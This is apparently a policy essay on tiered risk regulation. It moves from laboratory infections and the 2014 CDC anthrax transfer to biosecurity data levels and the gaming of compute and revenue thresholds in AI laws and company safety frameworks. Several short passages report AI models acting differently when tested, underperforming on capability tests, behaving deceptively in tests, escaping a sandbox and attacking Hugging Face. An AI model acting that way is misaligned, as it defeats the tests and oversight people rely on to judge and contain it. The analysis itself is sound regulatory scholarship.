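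Which tier looks more dangerous depends on what one counts. In 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long and sometimes disabling fever. The release caused 10,528 infections, about 34 times the review's total of 309 laboratory infections. Factories like this one grow bacteria in much larger volumes than most research does.

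Half of the infections in the review came from one group 2 bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, which causes food poisoning. Teachers often use it in microbiology courses. In late 2010, health officials in New Mexico identified three people with the same strain. One was a student and the others were children of students, according to CDC's *2011 Salmonella Outbreak Associated with Lab Exposure*. By the following June there were 109 cases across the country. CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Human Salmonella Typhimurium Infections* reports that patients ranged in age from under 1 to 91, that 12% went to hospital and that one died.

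Babies can be exposed without entering a laboratory because the bacteria can travel home on lab coats, pens, notebooks and phones, as CDC's *2014 Salmonella Typhimurium Infections* later warned students. By then there had been a second outbreak, with 41 cases and no deaths, although 36% of patients went to hospital, according to Food Safety News' *CDC Reports 42 Salmonella Typhimurium Illnesses Linked to Labs* (2014). A third outbreak made 24 people ill in 16 states in 2017. The University of North Carolina (UNC, 2017) told its staff that the strain was closely related to the earlier ones.

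Three outbreaks of related strains in seven years suggest that laboratories were slow to fix a known problem. The WHO recommends an inexpensive remedy, which is to replace a dangerous agent with a weakened or harmless one where possible. For example, a student can learn to grow bacteria using a strain that doesn't cause disease.

The 81% does not show that group 2 work is the most dangerous. The 2010–11 outbreak raised the share, but it would still be 71% without it. The bigger problem is that these figures only count infections. Calculating a rate would require dividing them by the number of workers, hours or procedures, and nobody knows those numbers for most laboratories.

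*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that there were 38 BSL-4 laboratories in the world around 2010. BSL-3 laboratories had no official worldwide count, only an estimate of several thousand, including 1,362 in the US in 2008. BSL-2 laboratories are far more common, since they include most ordinary hospital and teaching laboratories.

Group 2 agents caused 251 infections in the review and group 3 agents caused 39, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1. Work with group 2 agents was safer per hour if people did ten times as much of it as work with group 3 agents, but about twice as dangerous if they did three times as much. The review doesn't show which is true. It also counted infections by the agent's risk group, not the laboratory's biosafety level, so it doesn't directly test the levels.

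In 2010, about 10,600 American workers had approved access to "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government controls most strictly. Laboratories reported 11 infections from these agents between 2004 and 2010, which gives a rough rate of about 1.5 a year for every 10,000 workers. No comparable figure exists for BSL-2 laboratories, because nobody keeps a list of everyone who works in them.

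Reporting also differs between tiers. A student with food poisoning may never suspect the laboratory, whereas a case of plague in a researcher will be investigated. The 2000–2021 review missed some officially recorded infections. It counted 153 *Salmonella* Typhimurium infections in the US, but the three outbreaks alone had 174 cases. It may have left some out because the patients did not work in a laboratory. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) covered three more years and found 712 infections, more than twice the earlier review's total. Most of the increase probably reflects a wider search.

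Even Canada, which has a national reporting system, records very few laboratory-acquired infections. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine, six of them from *Salmonella* or *E. coli*. Most of the people infected were well educated and had years of experience. This may mean that experienced workers become careless, or only that they do most of the work. The data again lack the denominator needed to tell, which here is how much of the work experienced and inexperienced people each do.

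Blacksell and colleagues suggest several reasons why group 2 agents predominate among the infections. People may take less care with agents they consider mild, more people handle these agents, and research priorities have shifted. Only the first is a failure of tiers. The evidence supports the conclusion that lower-tier work causes a substantial number of infections and needs its own safeguards. It doesn't show that moving safeguards from the higher tiers to the lower ones would make anyone safer, since those safeguards may be why the higher tiers have few infections.

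### The 2014 anthrax incident

Tiers can also fail when material moves between them. In June 2014, scientists at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta wanted to know whether a faster method could identify anthrax. The instrument for this method was in a BSL-2 laboratory, so a scientist had to kill the bacteria at BSL-3 before taking them there. CDC (2014) describes in detail what happened next.

The scientist used a chemical treatment from colleagues who had tested it on *Brucella*. But anthrax bacteria, unlike *Brucella*, form spores, which are much harder to kill. The scientist treated the samples for ten minutes, put a little of each on a plate to see whether anything would grow, and left the rest in the chemicals. The colleagues had recommended waiting 48 hours for growth, but after a misunderstanding on the phone the scientist waited only 24. Nothing had grown, so the samples went to the BSL-2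 laboratories.

The CDC discovered the error only because the scientist had trouble opening the steriliser's door. They had meant to sterilise the plates and throw them away, but put them back in the incubator instead. A week later, a colleague found anthrax growing on one of them.

The samples that had moved were probably much safer than the plate, because they had spent 24 hours in the chemicals. In later experiments, that treatment killed nearly all of 50,000 spores, and four colonies grew from the survivors. Frieden, then the CDC's director, told Congress in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81 staff and that none had shown symptoms of anthrax.

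In the terms of the cost model, this was a false negative. Staff in the BSL-2 laboratories were unprotected because they trusted the test and had no reason to wear respirators for a sample that was supposedly dead. A tier scheme needs very reliable tests for moving something down a tier, since everyone at the lower tiers relies on the result.

In 2006 the same CDC laboratory had sent out anthrax samples that it wrongly believed were dead, and it responded with new checks on DNA extracted from dangerous bacteria. In 2014 the staff were preparing protein extracts rather than DNA, and they did not follow the procedure. A rule for everything leaving BSL-3 would have been harder to miss. After the 2014 incident, the CDC stopped all transfers of biological material out of its BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories until it had reviewed each one, and it promised checks at both the sending and the receiving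 end.

The scientist could also have avoided most of the danger by using a harmless strain, which would have been good enough for the experiment. A sorting error matters much less when the strain can't make anyone ill.

### Viruses that nobody has tested

Risk groups work best for agents that doctors have studied for decades. For a new agent, there may be too little information to assess the risk properly, and WHO advises laboratories to treat all such samples as potentially infectious. This is a kind of precautionary assignment, but it does not specify how much precaution is enough.

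The best-known dispute concerns bat coronaviruses. Shi Zhengli, who led research on them at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, told *Science* in 2020 that her laboratory did this work at BSL-2 or BSL-3. Ralph Baric, an American virologist whose team handled similar viruses at BSL-3, objected that BSL-2 has weaker safeguards and less oversight, and that staff infections are much more common there. Baric's last point has the denominator problem, but his first two do not depend on infection rates.

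The case for BSL-2 is that most bat viruses have never infected a person, as far as anyone knows, and that much of the work involves reading genetic sequences from samples with no live virus. The case for BSL-3 is that some of these viruses are close relatives of the SARS virus and can enter human cells. These arguments mostly concern different tasks. Under the WHO's approach, a laboratory could sequence killed samples under the core requirements and still need much stronger protection to grow live viruses in human cells or combine parts of different viruses.

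For live viruses related to SARS, precaution seems right. Suppose moving a project to BSL-3 costs an extra $1 million and a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The move is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a pandemic by more than one in ten million. Nobody can measure a probability that small, but it is hard to be confident that the reduction would be smaller than that. The argument doesn't depend on how COVID-19 began, which remains disputed.

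The US government has been trying to define which experiments with pathogens are too risky. A policy due to take effect on 6 May 2025 had two categories. The first covered research on listed agents that might produce certain dangerous results. The second covered research expected to create or enhance a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and this research needed approval from the government department funding it.

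On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace this policy. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and suspended it elsewhere at least until the new policy was ready. The term covers work that makes an agent more harmful or easier to spread and could have serious consequences for society. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

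A pause of this kind treats everything in scope the same way, but someone still has to decide what is in scope. The order's definition depends on what an experiment is meant to achieve or does achieve, and a scientist may not know the result until the experiment is over. Until officials replace the order's general terms with precise ones, cautious institutions may stop harmless work while others, interpreting the order differently, continue dangerous work.

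### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

When Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023, it said it had modelled them loosely on biosafety levels. It borrowed the numbering and the principle that more dangerous work needs stronger containment. Until the 2024 revision, it also used one label for both the danger and the safeguards, a mistake that the WHO had tried to correct.

Laboratories and AI companies both need people to follow procedures, and a careless transfer can undo good engineering in either. In both, the level of protection should also depend on the task. A model that answers questions in a chat window may need different safeguards from the same model running unsupervised with access to a company's servers, just as a killed sample needs less containment than ten litres of live culture.

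The comparison with biosafety levels fails most clearly on what people know at the start. A scientist who orders a vial of Ebola virus already knows what is in it. An AI developer learns what a new model can do by training and testing it, and may need BSL-3-style precautions before the tests are finished. New models are therefore more like newly collected bat viruses than like Ebola. The anthrax incident is the nearest laboratory equivalent of a weak capability test, because the scientist saw no growth after 24 hours and took that as evidence that nothing could grow.

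Models are also difficult to test because, unlike bacteria, they might behave differently if they detect a test.

The purpose of containment also differs, since a laboratory tries to let nothing out, while an AI company makes money by giving millions of people access to its model. Biosafety is mainly about preventing accidents. The WHO uses the term "biosecurity" for preventing theft and deliberate misuse, and Anthropic's safeguards against weapons mostly belong in that category. Unlike airflow controls and gloves, a misuse filter has to work against people who are trying to defeat it.

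Microbes change more slowly than AI models. The tuberculosis bacterium has needed similar precautions for decades, so a laboratory can spend years building a suitable facility. Anthropic and OpenAI release new models every few months, and a safeguard adequate for one model may not be adequate for the next.

### Tiers for biological data

Sorting the data that goes into a model, rather than the model itself, reduces some of these difficulties. Doni Bloomfield, Jassi Pannu and others proposed this in *Science* in February 2026. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), contains most of the detail and sets out five "Biosecurity Data Levels" (BDLs).

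The proposal concerns specialised models that learn from genetic sequences or proteins much as a chatbot learns from text. There is some evidence that leaving out data makes them less capable. The developers of two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, excluded certain viral data from training, and both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. But when researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it improved, including at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus could escape the immune system.

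| Level | Data | Who gets access, and how |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, the vast majority | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs, download limits and checks for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics survive, avoid detection or jump between species | People with a verified identity, using hardware keys; hidden marks in the data help to trace leaks |
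| BDL-3 | Data on what makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and medicines | Approved projects, in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural ones | Researchers who pass screening in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

In a secure research environment, scientists bring their software to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Medical researchers already use such environments for patients' records. Few of these can handle large AI training runs, so Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a shared one for small laboratories.

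The scheme would cover only new data. Scientists would classify a dataset before collecting it, a committee would review their decision by a fixed deadline, and they could appeal to an independent body. A new government board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as laboratories with federal grants. In the Fordham Now interview *Could AI Be Used to Make Bioweapons*, Bloomfield argued that regulating the models directly would be difficult because they are becoming cheap to build. Experiments on viruses still take skill and money, so there are fewer places to regulate.

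The names of the levels could mislead people. BDL-3 data need not come from a BSL-3 laboratory, and the paper says the two systems have no relationship beyond the name. A different name might have been wiser, since the WHO found that people confused risk groups with biosafety levels, which are related.

A larger problem is the data that is already public. Judd (2026) points out that US rules on select agents cover physical possession but not genetic sequences, many of which anyone can download. Someone could use those sequences to retrain a model whose developer had left them out of its training data, a risk Pannu acknowledged in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Restricting new sequences at BDL-1 may therefore achieve little for well-studied viruses. The case for BDL-3 and BDL-4 is stronger, because data linking genetic changes to their effects is scarcer and the most worrying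 experiments may not have happened yet.

This assumes that a model needs such data to learn dangerous things, which Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. Some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and if larger ones can infer the rest, the levels would need revision. Sorting data avoids testing every model, but someone still has to test whether the tiers match what models learn from the data.

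They criticise existing research rules for asking scientists what they can "reasonably anticipate" from an experiment, which is too vague to apply consistently. Yet each of their own restricted levels covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system something. They want the board to replace these descriptions with lists of viral families, data types and quantities. Until it does, two scientists with similar data could easily choose different levels.

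Restrictions on data access could do the most damage in an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a commentary by a researcher at the University of Virginia, notes that scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020 and were studying how it enters human cells within weeks. Companies used this work to design vaccines before the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic in March. Much of the data from this work might have been classed as BDL-3 or BDL-4.

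Under the proposal, the board could lift restrictions during an outbreak, but according to the commentary, a committee probably could not act in time, while nobody yet knows how serious the outbreak is. An exception that began automatically, for instance when a country reported a new human virus, and expired unless the board renewed it, would answer much of this objection. It would also release some dangerous data about viruses that turned out not to spread. That seems acceptable for a short period, because the people who most need the data are the ones trying to stop the disease.

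Restricting data also hinders science in normal times. The most competitive AI models learn from enormous amounts of general data, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), so excluding large parts of it could make them worse at useful work such as designing vaccines. Secure access reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, especially for researchers abroad. And if other countries don't adopt similar rules, laboratories there could publish data that American laboratories must restrict.

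A parallel proposal, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), would sort the finished tools and their users. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) welcomes both schemes, but warns that universities reward academics for releasing software openly and may give them little credit for controlling access to it. The same incentives could apply to data.

Putting a dataset at too low a level is harder to correct than putting it at too high a level. If the board puts a dangerous dataset at BDL-0, people will copy it, and the board cannot recall the copies. Putting a harmless dataset at BDL-4 delays researchers, but the board can release the data once someone shows that it is safe. That favours starting new kinds of data on dangerous viruses at a higher level and moving them down with experience, provided that the review happens and the deadlines are met.

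## Staying below the line: threshold gaming

A company may deliberately put its product in too low a tier because the higher tier costs more, whereas a scientist who puts a dangerous dataset in too low a tier may have made an honest mistake. A company's temptation to do this depends on how much more the higher tier costs and how suddenly the cost rises.

Suppose a law imposes duties costing $5 million a year on every company with revenue above $500 million, and a company makes 10 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue. If it grows from $500 million to $520 million, it gains $2 million in profit but pays $5 million for the duties. Growing past $500 million raises its profit only if revenue exceeds $550 million, so a company that would otherwise end up between $500 million and $550 million earns more by stopping at $500 million.

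Now suppose the duties cost one cent for each dollar of revenue above $500 million. A company with $1 billion in revenue still pays $5 million, but every extra dollar of revenue leaves it nine cents better off, so it has no reason to stop at the line. Economists call a sudden jump in cost a "notch" and a change in the rate a "kink".

Safety duties tend to create notches, where obligations jump at a threshold, because many of these duties are hard to divide. A company can't usefully write a tenth of a safety framework, for example. Lawmakers can still make each jump smaller by spreading the duties over several thresholds.

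### The French 50-employee rule

The best-known measurement of threshold gaming comes from French labour law. A firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and follow a more demanding procedure for mass redundancies. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 to measure the cost of these duties.

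Without the rule, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. Instead, there was a bulge just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. The bulge and the gap above it indicate how much growth firms gave up to avoid the duties. From this, the economists estimated that the duties cost firms above the line the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

The economists put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Firms that stopped at 49 employees account for only part of this. In their model, firms above the line also hire fewer people, and some workers stay unemployed if wages don't adjust. The estimates leave out whatever workers gained from the duties, such as safer workplaces, so they do not show that France should have abolished the rule.

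Some firms clustered below the threshold only because they under-reported their staff, as Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) found in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* by comparing declared headcounts with payroll records. The difference between real and reported size matters for AI too. A developer that trains a less capable model to stay below a line may have lowered the risk, as in Kaplow's analysis of exemptions, but one that merely counts its operations differently has not.

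Since 2020, France has applied many duties only after a firm has been above the line for five years in a row. This protects firms that cross the line briefly, but a similar delay would suit AI badly because a model can be obsolete long before five years are up.

### Compute and revenue lines

AI laws mostly use training compute and revenue as proxies. The EU AI Act uses compute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses both, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains. New York adopted the same two thresholds when it amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

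| Law | Line | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California and New York | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| California and New York | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in revenue the year before | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise risk assessments |

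Training compute is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model can acquire much of the larger one's skill with a fraction of the computation.

According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models, meaning trained on their answers, if the computation cost more than $5 million. The definitions in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, do not mention distillation. The EU AI Act's recitals count the computation used to make synthetic training data, so generating the larger model's answers would add to the smaller model's total. But the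 recitals do not mention the computation used to train the larger model, which is usually much greater.

A model can also do better with more computation when it is used, by reasoning for longer or making more attempts. If it solves a task on 10% of independent tries, it has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that a US government testing centre saw this programming model still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours and 50 million tokens (short pieces of text). The legal thresholds apply to training, so they don't count this later computation.

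Regulators also have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the company can't find out that figure, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

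A relative limit makes sense if small changes have small effects, but it allows the largest modifications to the largest models. A company can use just under 10²⁵ operations to modify a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵, and just under 10²⁶ to modify one trained with 3 × 10²⁶, without becoming a provider. Modifications well below those limits might matter if they target a dangerous skill, as further training Evo 2 on human viruses did.

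The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* describes an earlier California bill that would have covered any version of a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. New York's current text counts the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with that of the original training run. But it seems to make a company a frontier developer only if the company itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to meet the threshold. If so, a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's model would fall outside the law.

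Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are, since a well-funded start-up can train a very capable one before it sells anything. The threshold also takes effect with a delay, so a developer that earned $100 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028 would not face the larger set of duties until January 2029. Both states count the revenue of affiliates, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting into several firms under the same owner.

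Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The same objection applies to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, although a law with lighter duties may also inspire less confidence.

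### No evidence of clustering so far

No study appears to show AI developers clustering below any of these lines, and many have openly crossed one of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025. This is weak evidence about whether developers avoid the lines, because the EU's duties for such models did not begin until that August.

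Clustering just below a compute threshold would be hard to detect even if it existed. France has thousands of firms with close to 50 employees, but only a few companies train models near 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and many of them keep their figures secret. If outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, nobody outside a company will notice that it cut a training run by a tenth.

Even a developer that visibly cuts its training compute may just have become more efficient, in which case it would have made the same cut wherever the threshold was. If the Commission raised its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and a cluster of models just below the old threshold moved to just below the new one, that would be good evidence of gaming. Internal plans that gave the threshold as the reason for a smaller training run would also be good evidence.

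Developers probably have little incentive at the moment to stay below the American thresholds, because the duties above them are light. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework but mostly decides what goes in it. Such light duties also protect people less.

Companies may also find it easier to argue for a different line than to stay below the existing one. California's lawmakers raised SB 53's revenue line from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. A developer with $300 million in revenue therefore escaped the larger duties without changing its models or its accounts. In New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an amendment to the act replaced a test based on computation with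 the same $500 million revenue line. The original test had covered companies that spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models, so it could reach a developer with no revenue. Lobbying is a legitimate part of making laws, but it can have the same effect on a developer's obligations as gaming.

### When a developer moves its own line

A developer that writes its own safety policy can change it without persuading lawmakers. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3 for the first time. The standard had previously been meant to stop the company's own employees, among others, from stealing a model's weights. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", a category that covered employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

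Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected on LessWrong that this could exempt many of Anthropic's technical staff, and argued that a company should not quietly lower a standard just before it has to meet it. Anthropic had listed the change in its public record of policy updates, and said it would keep treating insider risk as a priority.

A reasonable argument for the narrower standard is that ASL-3 mainly concerns weapons made by people with basic training, few of whom could recruit an employee with access to the weights. But this was equally true when Anthropic wrote the broader standard. The timing suggests that the company had found the original too hard to meet. If so, that is useful to know, and it would have been better for Anthropic to say so plainly before the deadline was so close.

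OpenAI made a larger change in April 2025, when it removed a whole category of risk, persuasion, from its Preparedness Framework. In the first version, a model reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. The second version tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It said it would deal with the risk by restricting political uses of its products, investigating influence operations and supporting laws on labelling AI content.

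*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that these measures suit ordinary propaganda and would be useless against a model that could persuade almost anyone of anything. Such a model might also convince people that nothing was wrong, so a harm that was reversible in theory might never be reversed. The objection seems right for the old Critical level, if a model could ever reach it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which also criticized the new framework, agreed with dropping the category and described models that deceive people as a bigger concern than models that change people's political views.

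OpenAI had some incentive to remove persuasion. In 2024 it had rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked release without further safeguards. There is no public evidence that a later model was about to reach that level.

The category has since partly returned. OpenAI lists "harmful manipulation" among four risks in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the same four. OpenAI has set tiers for the other three but describes its work on manipulation as "exploratory", and it still prefers to watch for misuse after release. A public list can therefore make a company address a risk it has dropped, but the company still can't set a threshold if nobody knows how to measure it.

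### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. The model had reached the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI considered reaching them necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, and decided it could not rule out the danger.

The Preparedness Framework requires, among other things, that a model rated High for cybersecurity have strong safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". This requirement has no further condition, but the risk described next to it concerns models that also have "long-range autonomy", meaning they can carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

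The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the required safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Under SB 53, large developers must comply with their own published frameworks, so a company can now be fined for breaking a rule it once adopted voluntarily.

OpenAI replied that only a model with both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy needs the safeguards, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It acknowledged that its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a later version. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

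Ten months before the release, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the framework left unclear whether its misalignment safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. The commentary was highly critical of OpenAI, so it is good evidence that a careful reader could be unsure and that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity to excuse the release.

But OpenAI chose the interpretation that suited it when it had a model ready to release. It also had no robust test of long-range autonomy, and relied on proxies and staff judgement. Its report on the model described steady progress through long attacks, "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on measures of autonomous work. OpenAI had treated uncertainty about hacking as a reason for more protection, and it could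 have done the same for autonomy.

The two interpretations differ less in practice than they seem to. The framework lets OpenAI show that a misaligned model is safe by arguing that the model cannot act autonomously. Under the stricter interpretation, OpenAI could have made this argument in a formal safeguards report, and its internal safety group would have had to decide whether the evidence was good enough. If it wasn't, OpenAI would have needed other safeguards. Its monitoring of internal use would not have been enough, because it checked what models had done only afterwards, which OpenAI acknowledged fell short of what such a report would need.

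California's Attorney General declined to confirm or deny an investigation, so the legal question remains open. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception does not appear to cover the separate duty to follow the framework. A court might therefore have to decide what OpenAI's rule meant, even if it accepted that OpenAI had honestly misread it.

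In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that its new Frontier Governance Framework would serve as its framework under California's SB 53, while the Preparedness Framework would remain a separate policy that can go further. Anthropic had made a similar division before the law took effect. Future disputes may turn out differently, because a company that breaks its voluntary policy would probably not violate its duty to follow the framework it adopted under the law. A materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk could still be illegal.

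This division has a benefit, because a company that faces a fine for breaking any promise has a reason to promise very little. But OpenAI's legal framework, which outsiders can enforce, is the vaguer of the two documents. It commits the company only to "appropriate" safeguards that bring risk to an acceptable level, and it omits the specific requirement that caused the dispute. If OpenAI breaches the more precise document, outsiders can only criticise the company.

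### Telling learning from evasion

Loosening a threshold is not in itself evidence of gaming, because companies have to be able to correct bad thresholds. The timing of the change is a better guide. A company that loosens a threshold long before any model is near it can't be doing so to release a particular model. A change in the last week before a release deserves more suspicion, especially if the company had the same evidence a year earlier.

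If a developer replaces a safeguard with another that works as well, it has probably learned something. If it only removes the safeguard, it should be able to point to evidence that the danger was smaller than it had thought. Its later behaviour can also indicate why it made a change. Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated AI research in July 2026 but announced in November that it had met the threshold anyway, which makes it less likely that the revision was meant to avoid it.

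By these criteria, Anthropic's change to its security standard looks worse than OpenAI's removal of persuasion, although persuasion may prove the more serious omission. The GPT-5.3-Codex case falls between them, because the ambiguity was real but OpenAI resolved it far too late.

Failing to change a rule can also cause trouble. The Preparedness Framework said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before OpenAI had done so.

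State law gives outsiders some help in judging such changes. In both California and New York, a large developer must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. But the developer could change a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change almost a month later. It would be better if a looser rule applied only to models whose testing began after the developer published the rule. This would sometimes delay a harmless model because of a rule everyone agreed was mistaken, so an outside body could have the power to grant exceptions.

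### Making lines harder to game

Using several criteria makes thresholds harder to game only if meeting any one of them is enough to trigger the duties. SB 53 applies its larger set of duties only to developers that exceed both the compute line and the revenue line, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either. SB 1047 similarly covered a new model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Once computation cost less than $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, the ratio of those two figures, a developer could have crossed the compute line and still been exempt.

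A better rule might cover any model that uses a lot of computation, does well on tests of dangerous abilities, or has very many users. To avoid the rule, a developer would then have to stay below all three thresholds. But more criteria also mean more false positives and more checking, so it would be better to apply them to the lighter duties first than to the heaviest.

Regulators can also have the power to place a model in a higher-risk category when it falls below the threshold. The Commission can classify a model below 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk after considering factors such as its abilities, its training data and how many people use it. This power also counters the use of distillation to stay below the line, because the Commission can look at what the small model does. A provider whose model is above the line can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

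California's lawmakers gave up similar flexibility. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year, starting by January 2027, and they take effect only if the legislature passes them. Requiring legislation protects developers from sudden or politically motivated changes, but it could leave an outdated threshold in place for years.

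A threshold can also be in the wrong place without anyone gaming it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and KQED found that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The law covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage, and it excludes deceptive behaviour during tests designed to produce it. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

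Independent testing checks the measurements themselves, which is especially useful because models can underperform on capability tests, so a low score doesn't always prove low ability. But California and New York both weakened this part of their laws. California dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030. New York's original law required an annual audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the amended version only requires large developers to explain how they use outside testers.

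Outside testers sometimes find less danger than the company does. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of the scenarios in OpenAI's own test of complete cyberattacks, but solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's separate test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI was right to keep the High rating, since the model's failure on one test could not rule the danger out. Because results can differ this much between tests, a regulator should not let a developer choose a single tester, or publish only the result that puts its model in the lower tier.

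The two sides in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute disagreed about what the rule required as well as what the model could do, so testing alone would not have settled it. An auditor who read the framework before the release could have made OpenAI say publicly, before it knew the model's scores, whether the autonomy condition applied.

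## What happens in the lower tiers

A tier scheme can fail even if nobody games it, because the lower tiers usually contain most of what it covers and get the least attention. Serious harm can come from these tiers if many small risks add up, if an item turns out to be more dangerous than anyone believed, or if an item becomes more dangerous while nobody is watching closely enough to notice.

Suppose a regulator oversees 10 high-risk sites that each cause $1 million of damage a year and 20,000 low-risk sites that each cause $1,000. Together, the low-risk sites cause $20 million, twice as much as the high-risk ones. It still makes sense to inspect the high-risk sites first, because a visit to one could prevent up to $1 million of damage, compared with at most $1,000 at a low-risk site. Small risks that add up therefore call for measures that reach thousands of sites at once, such as safer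 equipment.

### What regulators mean by "low risk"

Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, studied how four environmental regulators in the UK and Ireland handle the risks they consider minor. They found that "low risk" means "low priority", and that money affects the label. Departments exaggerate their own risks to get more staff. A regulator may call only as many risks "high" as it can afford to manage. A regulator also has a reason to move firms into higher risk categories if those firms pay higher fees. An AI company that can monitor only some of its work could easily make the same mistake and treat the rest as safe.

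The label also depends on how a regulator groups risks. If thousands of farms each wash a little waste from their milking parlours into a river, a regulator would rate each farm as low-risk on its own but the practice as a whole as high-risk.

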